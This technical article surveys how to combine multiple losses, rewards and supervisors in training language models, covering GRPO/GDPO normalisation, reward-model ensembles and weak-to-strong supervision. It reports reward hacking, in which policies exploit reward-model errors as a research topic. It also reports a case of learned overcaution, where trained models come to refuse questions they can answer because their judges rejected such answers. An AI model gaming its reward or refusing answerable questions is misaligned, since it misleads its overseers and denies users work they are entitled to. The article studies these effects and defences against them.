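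The rules therefore suit different goals. In *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields*, Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel (2011) explain that maximum likelihood requires equal probability on every correct output, while minimising the expected error requires only that wrong outputs get no probability. The log-sum rule has the same requirement as the expected error. On two datasets for ranking search results, minimising the expected error generally worked better than maximum likelihood. A developer has reason to want equal probabilities when the model should produce varied attempts, but not when one good answer is enough.

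Recent work on language models still averages the losses when the aim is variety. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) trains on several responses to each prompt, instead of selecting one, to learn the whole distribution of responses. Correct answers then compete for probability, as *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) points out. A model asked to name a president may divide its probability between "Barack" and "George", so a low probability for each name doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsure.

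### Matching answers to control tokens

A newer method uses a minimum without dropping any answer. In *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) reserve six special tokens, each of which can start a piece of reasoning. For every question, they have four worked solutions from other models. At each training step, the program computes the loss of each solution after each token, assigns each solution a different token to minimize the total loss, and trains on all four resulting pairs.

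They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year. These are the percentages correct on the 2025 problems:

| Training on the same four solutions | Single attempt | Majority of 6 attempts | Majority of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, random tokens | 51.96 | 70.00 | 76.67 |
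| Joint training, random assignment | 55.10 | 67.58 | 80.00 |
| Joint training, best assignment | 58.13 | 73.94 | 86.67 |

Random assignment, which does not minimise anything, produced about half of the 6.2-point gain on single attempts. The first two rows have nearly the same objective, since both pair solutions with tokens at random, so that half probably comes from how training grouped the solutions into steps or which token the researchers used for testing. The best assignment has a clearer advantage when the final answer is chosen by a vote over several attempts. Its six tokens led to reasoning of different lengths and accuracy, whereas the reasoning was similar across tokens with random assignment. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, random assignment scored 62.3% on single attempts, higher than the best assignment's 60.4%.

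### When the data show only one of the answers

All these rules are identical if the developer stores a single answer per question. Two theoretical papers examine what is lost by storing only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the learner knows a list of possible marking schemes, one of which is right, and sees one correct answer to each question. They prove that natural forms of maximum likelihood can fail however much data there is.

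Their second proof works roughly as follows. Suppose scheme A accepts 10 answers and scheme B accepts 11. They share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a scheme's answers gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/11 under B, so maximum likelihood selects A. If B is right, the model is correct only one time in ten, even though repeating the demonstrated answer would always be correct.

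Joshi and colleagues instead give each scheme a weight and choose the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, the learner removes every scheme that rejects it, then doubles the weight of any remaining scheme that rejects the learner's answer. When the demonstrations are always correct, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of schemes, or 10 for 1,024 schemes. As with the log-sum rule, the weights depend on the current prediction, but here they apply to theories about which answers are correct.

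Seeing all the correct answers can make learning far easier. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with two possible cases. Either answer 1 is correct for every input, along with 2 or 3 depending on the input, or the correct answers are always 2 and 3. A learner that sees all the correct answers for one input knows which case holds, and can then give the same correct answer every time. But if it learns from a demonstrator who never shows answer 1, it can't tell which case holds and cannot succeed.

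Even when a model can learn a problem from single demonstrations, it may need far more of them than it would need full sets of correct answers. If each input has at most ℓ correct answers, reaching an error rate of ε can take a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε^ℓ, compared with about 1/ε full sets. For three correct answers and an error rate of 1%, that is a million compared with a hundred, ignoring constants. A composite target that keeps only one answer per input therefore discards information that no combining rule can restore.

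### Worst-case weights and conflicting gradients

The maximum rule can also apply to whole datasets. Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, train a model to minimise

max over the permitted weights w of (w_1 · L_1 + … + w_K · L_K)

where L_k is the average of loss k over all the data. Training alternates between a step that changes the model to lower this sum and a step that moves weight towards the largest losses. Their losses were different formulas, such as cross-entropy and hinge loss, but each L_k could equally be the loss against one source's targets.

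Cortes and colleagues compared their method with equal weights on three datasets. On Adult, which involves predicting income from census data, their method lowered a neural network's hinge loss from 0.914 to 0.389 but raised another loss, the 1-norm, from 0.153 to 0.845. The error rate rose slightly, from 14.9% to 15.9%. The area under the ROC curve, which was not among the training losses, improved from 0.809 to 0.884. They did not compare their method with fixed weights tuned on held-out data, so the results don't show that it beats a careful choice of weights.

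Worst-case weighting protects against neglecting a valid source, but it gives a bad source great influence. Suppose three sources answer yes/no questions perfectly and a fourth answers by tossing a coin. With cross-entropy, any model that cannot memorise the coin tosses has an average loss of at least 0.693 on them, and the loss equals 0.693 only if every prediction is 0.5. Worst-case weighting therefore leads to a model that predicts 0.5 for everything. If the developer caps each weight at 0.4, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.875 under equal weights.

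Separate losses also make it possible to detect conflicting gradients. Two gradients conflict if a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. With targets of 0.8 and 0.0, this happens at every prediction between them. The conflict does no harm under plain averaging, because the two gradients cancel at the mean of the targets.

Some methods for training on several tasks remove the part of each gradient that opposes another. When an item has several targets for the same predicted number, this can stop training on that item. The gradient of each loss is a multiple of the same vector, the slope of the prediction with respect to the parameters, so two conflicting gradients point in opposite directions and removing the conflict leaves nothing. If the lowest target is 0.0 and the highest is 0.8, training on that item alone could stop at any prediction between them. These methods make more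 sense when the losses concern different outputs.

If all the losses are convex in the model's parameters, adaptive methods cannot reach a better compromise than well-chosen fixed weights, because any model that cannot improve one loss without worsening another also minimises some fixed weighted average of them. Adaptive methods can still save the developer a search for the weights. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, so only experiments can show whether an adaptive method improves on tuned weights for them. Simple adjustments may be enough. Cortes and colleagues mention GradNorm, which rescales gradients during training, but found that putting the losses on a common scale beforehand was sufficient for their experiments.

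### Where the protection against a bad target comes from

Under squared error or cross-entropy, averaging the losses trains the same model as averaging the targets, so the protection Yang credits to per-target training comes entirely from the rule for combining the losses. A composite target can often provide the same protection. For example, the median of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0 is 0.8, the same as the trimmed mean, and it stays 0.8 if the last target is −10. The median also doesn't depend on where training starts.

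Separate losses help when the targets for one item don't determine the right answer but the rest of the data can. If two sources answer 1 and 0, a merging rule that treats them alike has no basis for choosing between them. A model trained on thousands of similar items may give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and trimming then drops the 0 because it disagrees with that prediction. This helps on items that follow the general pattern but does harm on exceptions, so a developer who trims should check the dropped targets against a small trusted set, especially for rare classes.

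## Several reward signals in reinforcement learning

The plain policy gradient, the basic training rule of reinforcement learning, gives the same update whether a developer adds up several rewards and computes one gradient or computes a gradient for each reward and adds those up. This is not true of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, because it divides by the spread of the total reward.

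### Policy gradients and advantages

Researchers call the model in reinforcement learning a policy. It receives a prompt q and produces an answer o, and a reward function gives the answer a score R(o). Training tries to raise the average score. The gradient of that average with respect to the model's parameters is

average over sampled answers of R(o) · ∇ log π(o | q)

where π(o | q) is the probability that the policy gives this answer to this prompt, and ∇ log π(o | q) is the gradient of its logarithm. A step in that direction makes the answer more likely, and a higher reward makes the step larger. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the policy gradient is linear in the reward:

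average of (R_1 + R_2) · ∇ log π = average of R_1 · ∇ log π + average of R_2 · ∇ log π

The same holds for any weighted sum with fixed weights.

Most programs replace the reward with an advantage, which measures how much better an answer is than the policy's usual answers to the same prompt. The simplest version subtracts the average reward of several of those answers from each answer's reward. Subtracting the average makes the gradient less noisy and preserves the equality, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

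Programs often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers and use clipping to limit how far an answer's probability can move during those steps. The limit depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative, so clipping each reward's update separately can give a different result from clipping the combined update. Clipping does not affect the first step on a batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this first step is a weighted sum of the rewards' separate gradients.

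### How GRPO breaks the equality

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds up the rewards of each answer. Its advantage is

(answer's total reward − mean total in the group) / standard deviation of the totals in the group

The standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations, so the order of operations now matters. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and two rewards that are each 0 or 1:

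| Rewards of A | Rewards of B | Advantages, summed first | Advantages, normalised separately and then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

In the second row the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so GRPO gives −1 and +1. It treats an answer that earns both rewards the same as an answer that earns only one. Separate normalisation gives −1 and +1 for each reward, which add up to −2 and +2. (If a reward is the same for every answer in the group, its normalised value is 0.)

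In this small example, separate normalisation only restores the plain policy gradient, scaled by two. The totals differ from their means by 0.5 in the first row and 1 in the second, and the last column doubles both numbers. In larger groups, each reward can have its own standard deviation. If a share p of the answers earns a yes/no reward, its normalised values for success and failure differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is 2 when half the answers succeed and 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do, so separate normalisation gives more influence to rewards that almost every answer earns, or almost none.

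GRPO divides every reward in a group by the same number, so rewards with a wide range dominate the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between each reward and the advantage. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, but both are 0.71 when each reward is normalised separately.

They also show this effect in small language models trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and one of the models trained with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B, eventually answered in English instead. Another language model, used as a judge, rated its output better than the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% after training with each reward normalised separately.

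### GDPO step by step

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) comes from researchers at NVIDIA. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute the advantages as follows:

1. For each prompt and each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation for that reward.
2. Add up the normalised values for each answer, multiplying each by a weight if some goals matter more than others.
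3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues point out that the mean in step 3 is already zero, so the last step only rescales the sums. If the batch consists of the two rows in the table, the sums −1, +1, −2 and +2 have a standard deviation of 1.58, and the final advantages are ±0.63 and ±1.26. The second prompt still has twice the influence of the first, because the step divides every sum in the batch by the same number. This step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

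Developers have to apply the weights at step 2. Multiplying a raw reward by 0.1 has no effect, because step 1 divides that factor out.

Ichihara and colleagues had published the normalisation in the first two steps four months earlier. Zhu, Su and Liu also proposed it in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), where they called it multi-reward normalisation and applied it to models that identify aircraft, flowers and cars. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO.

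Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO partly by counting how many distinct advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more, but that alone is weak evidence, since adding random noise to the rewards would also increase the count. They also wrongly state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages when three answers earn a first reward of 1, 1 and 0 and a second reward of 0, 0 and 1. The normalised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they cancel. GRPO provides no learning signal here either, because all the totals are 1. With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO can separate answers with equal totals only if other answers in the group have different totals. With three or more rewards, it can sometimes do so even when all the totals are equal. For example, if four answers earn (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the normalised values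 add up to about −0.15 for the first two answers and +0.15 for the other two, because the first reward has a larger standard deviation than the others.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In tool calling, a model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. One reward was for a correct call and the other for correct format. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy and the share of outputs that broke the format or length rule, both in per cent. The mathematics results are for AIME, the competition described earlier.

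| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Rule broken, GRPO | Rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 19.3 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five training runs. In mathematics, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks) but higher accuracy in only ten. On AIME, both methods left the models less accurate than before training. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 55.4% accuracy, but 86% of its answers were over the length limit. The models therefore lost less accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO as their answers became shorter.

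The third task was programming, with rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. With all three rewards, the two methods' pass rates were within a percentage point of each other, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and broke the length limit less often.

To test whether restoring the plain policy gradient would be enough, the researchers trained the smaller tool-calling model with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantage linear in the reward again. Accuracy was 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format. The format reward probably had too little influence, because it runs only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. Ordinary GRPO at least magnifies the format reward in groups where every answer is equally correct.

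Changing the rewards had about as much effect as changing the normalisation. Halving the weight on length hardly altered how many AIME answers were too long. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO. The share of answers that were too long also rose, to 12.3% under GDPO and 29.2% under GRPO.

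### Correlated rewards

Rewards often rise and fall together. For example, a program that passes every test must also have valid syntax, compile and run. If each of these four conditions earns its own reward, normalising the rewards separately can count one success four times.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of the total reward is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the separate rewards. GRPO's denominator therefore grows when rewards are positively correlated, which shrinks the advantages. But a reward with a large range can outweigh this effect. CorrGRPO keeps the total reward in the numerator and replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation, which does not depend on range.

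They trained models to write code with seven rewards. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only for the largest model, and CorrGRPO beat both at every size. These results cast doubt on the original explanation of GDPO's gains, that it distinguishes combinations of rewards that GRPO treats alike. In the example with two answers, CorrGRPO gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 both for (0, 0) against (1, 0) and for (0, 0) against (1, 1). Like GRPO, it fails to distinguish the two cases, yet it trained better models than GDPO. How a method scales different rewards and prompts may matter more than whether it can distinguish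 every combination.

### When separate normalisation amplifies noise

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is risky when the remaining variation is mostly noise. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *SAW* with groups of four answers. Suppose the model has almost mastered one reward, and the answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on it, with the differences due only to noise. On a harder reward they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer is clearly the best, with a total nearly twice that of any other. But normalising each reward turns the first two answers' differences of 0.05 from the mean on the easier reward into −1.41 and +1.41. The normalised rewards then sum to 0.32 for the first answer and 0.84 for the second, so training favours the second.

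A reward that is exactly constant does no harm, because its normalised value is zero. The danger is greatest for scores from a learned model, which almost never tie, even when all the answers are equally good. Normalisation then stretches those scores to the same spread as a reward that carries real information. To limit this, a developer who knows roughly how noisy a reward is can add a constant of that size to its standard deviation before dividing.

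SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) instead weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, the coefficient is 0.04 for the nearly mastered reward and 1.73 for the harder one, so the noise loses almost all its influence. On a tool-calling benchmark, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy only slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6% to 36.6% for one with 3 billion. Without SAW, the larger model did slightly better with GRPO (36.3%) than with GDPO (35.6%).

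One weakness of the coefficient of variation is that it is very high for a reward that few answers earn, even if those few earn it by mistake. If a faulty check passes 1% of answers at random, its coefficient is about 10, and SAW would give it more weight than a useful reward that half the answers earn.

Wang and colleagues measure saturation directly. Their method multiplies each normalised reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the batch's average reward is to the maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 0.75, a reward at 95% of its maximum keeps about a tenth of its weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give correct and short answers, and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

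| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| GDPO with SAW weights | 47.4 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9 | 856 |

Both adaptive methods gained accuracy over GDPO by allowing longer answers, which is a different tradeoff between accuracy and brevity. A smaller fixed weight on length might have had a similar effect, but the comparison did not include one. The lead of the saturation-aware weights over SAW is uncertain because it rests on two training runs of one method and three of the other, and accuracy varied by about two points between runs.

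The same paper tests the effect of noise by setting the length reward to zero for a random 30% of answers, whatever their length. Compared with training on clean rewards, accuracy fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, 2.3 with SAW and 2.1 with saturation-aware weights. The total gain from training was about 10 to 12 points. With 10% of rewards corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run. In groups of four short answers, 30% corruption creates a false difference in length reward about three times out of four, and GDPO gives each of these differences as much weight as a difference in correctness.

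### Different goals and rival estimates

The right way to combine rewards depends on why they differ. Some rewards measure different goals, such as correctness and brevity. Others estimate the same goal, such as two models that both predict how much people will like an answer. To tell these cases apart, a developer can ask whether the rewards would still disagree without errors. Perfect measures of correctness and brevity would still disagree, because a correct answer can be long, while perfect predictions of the same people's opinion would agree.

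In the example with two answers, the better choice of advantages depends on whether the two rewards measure different goals or the same thing. If they measure different goals, an answer that earns both has achieved twice as much, so −2 and +2 make sense. If they measure the same thing, the second reward adds some confidence but doesn't show that the answer achieved anything more. If the rewards are exact copies, −1 and +1 are right, because −2 and +2 would count the same evidence twice.

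Rival estimates should also be weighted differently, according to their reliability. For different goals, equal influence is a reasonable default, though only the developer can say how much each one matters. One of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments shows the difference, although they present it as a test with several objectives. A program repeatedly chose among 50 actions whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Three rewards all reported the chosen action's true value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. (The second reward also included a small multiple of the first, which the following figures leave out.) If two actions differ by 1 in true value, the plain sums of their rewards differ by 0.3 times the noise. Normalising each reward separately raises this to 1.5 times the noise, which fits the faster learning they observed. The third reward alone would give 10 times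 the noise, so the best weighting would almost ignore the other two.

Many systems combine rewards for different goals with several estimates of the same goal. Zhu and colleagues use five rewards: one for format, one for length and three for correctness, which are based on exact match, another model's grade and similarity of meaning. If all five are normalised and added up, correctness gets three-fifths of the influence only because it is measured in three ways. The developer can avoid this by first merging the three estimates into one correctness reward and then weighting it against format and length.

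Penalizing disagreement between reward signals makes sense only when the signals estimate the same thing. Signals for different goals, such as correctness and brevity, normally disagree, so the penalty would lower the reward for an answer that is correct but long.

### Ensembles of reward models

When no program can check an answer, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The policy, which is the model trained to earn that reward, can then exploit the reward model's mistakes. At first, the predicted score and the true quality both rise, but after enough training the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and merge their scores into one. The scores are competing estimates of the same quality, so this is composite-target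 training applied to rewards.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to merge the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. The second also scores higher under the variance penalty, which with a multiplier of 0.5 reduces the first answer's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.5. Training on the mean gives the same policy gradient as training on separate rewards with equal weights, but the minimum and the variance penalty do not, because they depend on how the models' scores for the same answer compare with one another.

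The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to judge true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained an ensemble of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some experiments, they first reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They began by testing best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers (up to 12,500) and the ensemble picks the one it scores highest. True quality never declined as n grew when they used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. Final quality with an ensemble was about 30% higher than with a single reward model for clean labels and about 75% higher for noisy ones.

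In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced over-optimisation on their own, and removed it when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed this second penalty to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum can also depend on arbitrary constants. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt fits the data equally well. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 6 and another scores them 2 and 1. The minimums are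 2 and 1, so the first answer wins. If the second model had learned 12 and 11 instead, the minimums would be 5 and 6, and the second answer would win. The mean does not have this problem, because a constant raises both answers' means equally. They fixed the problem by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

In their main experiment, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles that combined models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, probably because their members had fewer mistakes in common. They also take more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists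 designs that need less compute: several small output layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons, or a single model with averaged parameters.

### Why shared errors survive

Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. Averaging the scores reduces only the models' individual errors. If the total errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, an average of five models has 60% of the error variance of a single model, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

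The more cautious rules don't help with shared errors either. Suppose a concise answer has a true quality of 1 and a rambling one 0.5, but every model overrates the rambling answer by 1. All the models then score the answers 1 and 1.5, so the mean, the median and the minimum all rank the rambling answer higher, and the disagreement penalty is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals the errors of individual judges but not an error they all make. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

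Eisenstein and colleagues found such biases in every task. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the reversed labels held little pattern for the reward models to learn in common. This may be one reason their ensembles worked so well.

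Using judges from different developers does not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from four developers as judges, including the model in training. The reward was their average confidence that an answer was correct. This average was smoother than a single judge's reward, but with longer training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The decline could be detected only by checking the model's answers against the known ones.

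Several judges can also make the same mistake. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that the mistakes a trained model picks up from its reward are the patterned ones, where a judge repeatedly rejects correct answers of a certain kind. The model learns to refuse such questions even though it has the knowledge to answer them, and training with a jury of judges that all reject those answers leads to the same refusals.

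## Several models or people as teachers of a language model

Judges that share a blind spot give a model the wrong reward. Models that supply training labels can mislead a student in the same way, which matters most when the student is meant to outperform its teachers.

### Learning from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model (the student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, served as the performance ceiling.

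The student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues explain this by looking at the examples similar to a wrongly labelled one. If most of them have correct labels, a student that treats similar inputs alike can't copy the mistake without getting the others wrong, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the mistake. Whether the student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of model it is. Suppose the supervisor labels every review with "incredible" positive and every review with "horrible" negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rule, and can also classify reviews that contain neither word.

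This mechanism corrects scattered mistakes. If the supervisor mislabels a whole kind of input, the labels on neighbouring inputs are wrong too. Several supervisors could help in that case if they mislabel different kinds of input.

### A direct comparison with five weak supervisors

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five small language models with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters to supervise a student model with 7 billion. In the first task, a model has to decide whether a proposed answer to a school science question from the SciQ dataset is right. The supervisors learned from 5,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 5,000 for the student. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%, and the ceiling was 89.8%.

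The researchers compared three ways to use the five labels. The naive baseline computes a cross-entropy loss against each supervisor's label and averages the losses. FlyingSquid, a label model like Snorkel's, merges the labels into one soft label. In the main method, which they call Bayesian, the student outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Evidence of 8 for yes and 2 for no means a probability of 0.8, and so does evidence of 80 and 20, but with much more certainty. The loss for a label of class k is

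−log(evidence for k / total evidence) + penalty on evidence for the other classes

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalizes the student for being certain about something a supervisor contradicts. For each supervisor, the program computes this loss for every class and weights it by the probability the supervisor gave to that class, then averages over the supervisors.

The second task is slot filling, extracting details such as a time or a place from a spoken command. Here the merged target comes from "joint decoding", in which each supervisor proposes five answers, all the supervisors score all the proposals, and the student trains on the one with the best weighted score. The table gives accuracy for SciQ and an F1 score with partial credit for slot filling, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. Self-training adds a second loss that rewards the student for confidence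 in its own prediction, and its weight increases during training.

| Supervision | SciQ | SciQ with self-training | Slot filling | Slot filling with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 83.2 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Five, averaged losses | 83.2 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| Five, merged target | 83.2 | 85.5 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Five, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 |

On SciQ without self-training, the three methods tied, so modelling uncertainty added nothing. They beat the average single supervisor by 2.3 points but only equalled the best one, so the main benefit of combining supervisors was not having to know which was best. With self-training, averaging the losses put the student 1.0 point ahead of the best single supervisor, and the Bayesian loss added another 1.3. The pattern was stronger on CosmosQA, a set of reading questions. With three supervisors and self-training,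 the Bayesian student reached 76.0%, compared with 70.6% for FlyingSquid and 73.1% for the best single supervisor, but without self-training all three methods were within a point of one another.

The Bayesian loss equals a single loss on the mean of the supervisors' probabilities, so the gain does not come from keeping their labels apart. The two are equal because the loss multiplies each class's term by the supervisors' probabilities and adds up the results, which makes it linear in those probabilities, penalty included. Five supervisors that all assign yes a probability of 0.6 give the student the same training signal as three that assign it 1 and two that assign it 0. The method changes the student's own loss, and the evidence penalty may help by stopping self-training from making the student's predictions near-certain where the supervisors disagree.

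Supervisors agree on around 75% of SciQ questions, which Cui and colleagues consider low and take as a sign that the supervisors complement each other. But two models that are each right on 71% of yes/no questions would agree on only 59% if their errors were independent. If they agree on 75%, both are wrong on about 16%, twice the 8% expected with independent errors.

Slot filling is the only task where merging the supervisors' answers substantially lowered the score. Joint decoding scored 70.3 with three supervisors, 71.1 with four and 67.1 with five. The fifth was bad at scoring the others' answers, and when it only proposed answers, the score recovered to 70.6. Adding the fifth supervisor did not hurt training with averaged losses, but that method also gave the student five answers per command instead of one. The form of the labels mattered more than either of these choices. With the Bayesian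 method, hard labels for each token scored 65.6 and soft labels scored 72.1.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Weighting supervisors by accuracy can be a mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that supervisors should be judged by the error that remains after the student has learned from the labels.

Suppose the true answer is a straight-line function of the input, and the student can only learn straight lines. Supervisor A's labels are always 0.5 too high, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Supervisor B's labels jump rapidly between 2 too high and 2 too low, which gives an error of 4. A student trained on A's labels learns a line that is 0.5 too high, while one trained on enough of B's labels learns the right line, because the jumps cancel. Choosing weights to minimise the error of the combined labels gives A 94% of the weight and leaves the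 student with an error of 0.22, whereas putting all the weight on B would reduce the student's error to zero.

For squared error and a student of this kind, Li and Cai prove that the student's error is

A₀ + mean square of the representable part of (w_1 · e_1 + … + w_m · e_m)

where A₀ is the error the student would have with correct labels, e_j is supervisor j's error and the weights sum to 1. The "representable part" is what the student is able to fit. Two sets of supervisors can have the same errors, and even the same correlations between their errors, and still produce very different students. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

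The students' predictions here are linear in their training labels, as when a developer trains only a final layer on fixed features. Training one student on the weighted mean label then gives the same predictions as training one student per supervisor and averaging their predictions with the same weights. The choice between separate and merged training therefore doesn't affect the predictions, though the choice of weights does.

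Unlabelled data cannot determine the best weights for the supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct labels differ, but each supervisor gives the same labels in both. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. A small number of correct labels is enough to choose good weights. The number required depends on how many ways the candidate students differ, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors, and not on the size of the student. With five supervisors, true labels between −1 and 1 and plenty of unlabelled data, 100 correct labels bring the expected excess error down to at most 0.04.

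The practical importance is still uncertain. All the experiments are synthetic, and fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear in the labels. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Language models' errors have structure, but nobody has yet measured this correlation for language models.

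### When refining the labels fails

A developer can also try to improve the weak labels before training on them. In label refinement, the developer prompts the strong model with some weakly labelled examples and uses the new answers it generates as training targets. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which refinement cannot fully succeed.

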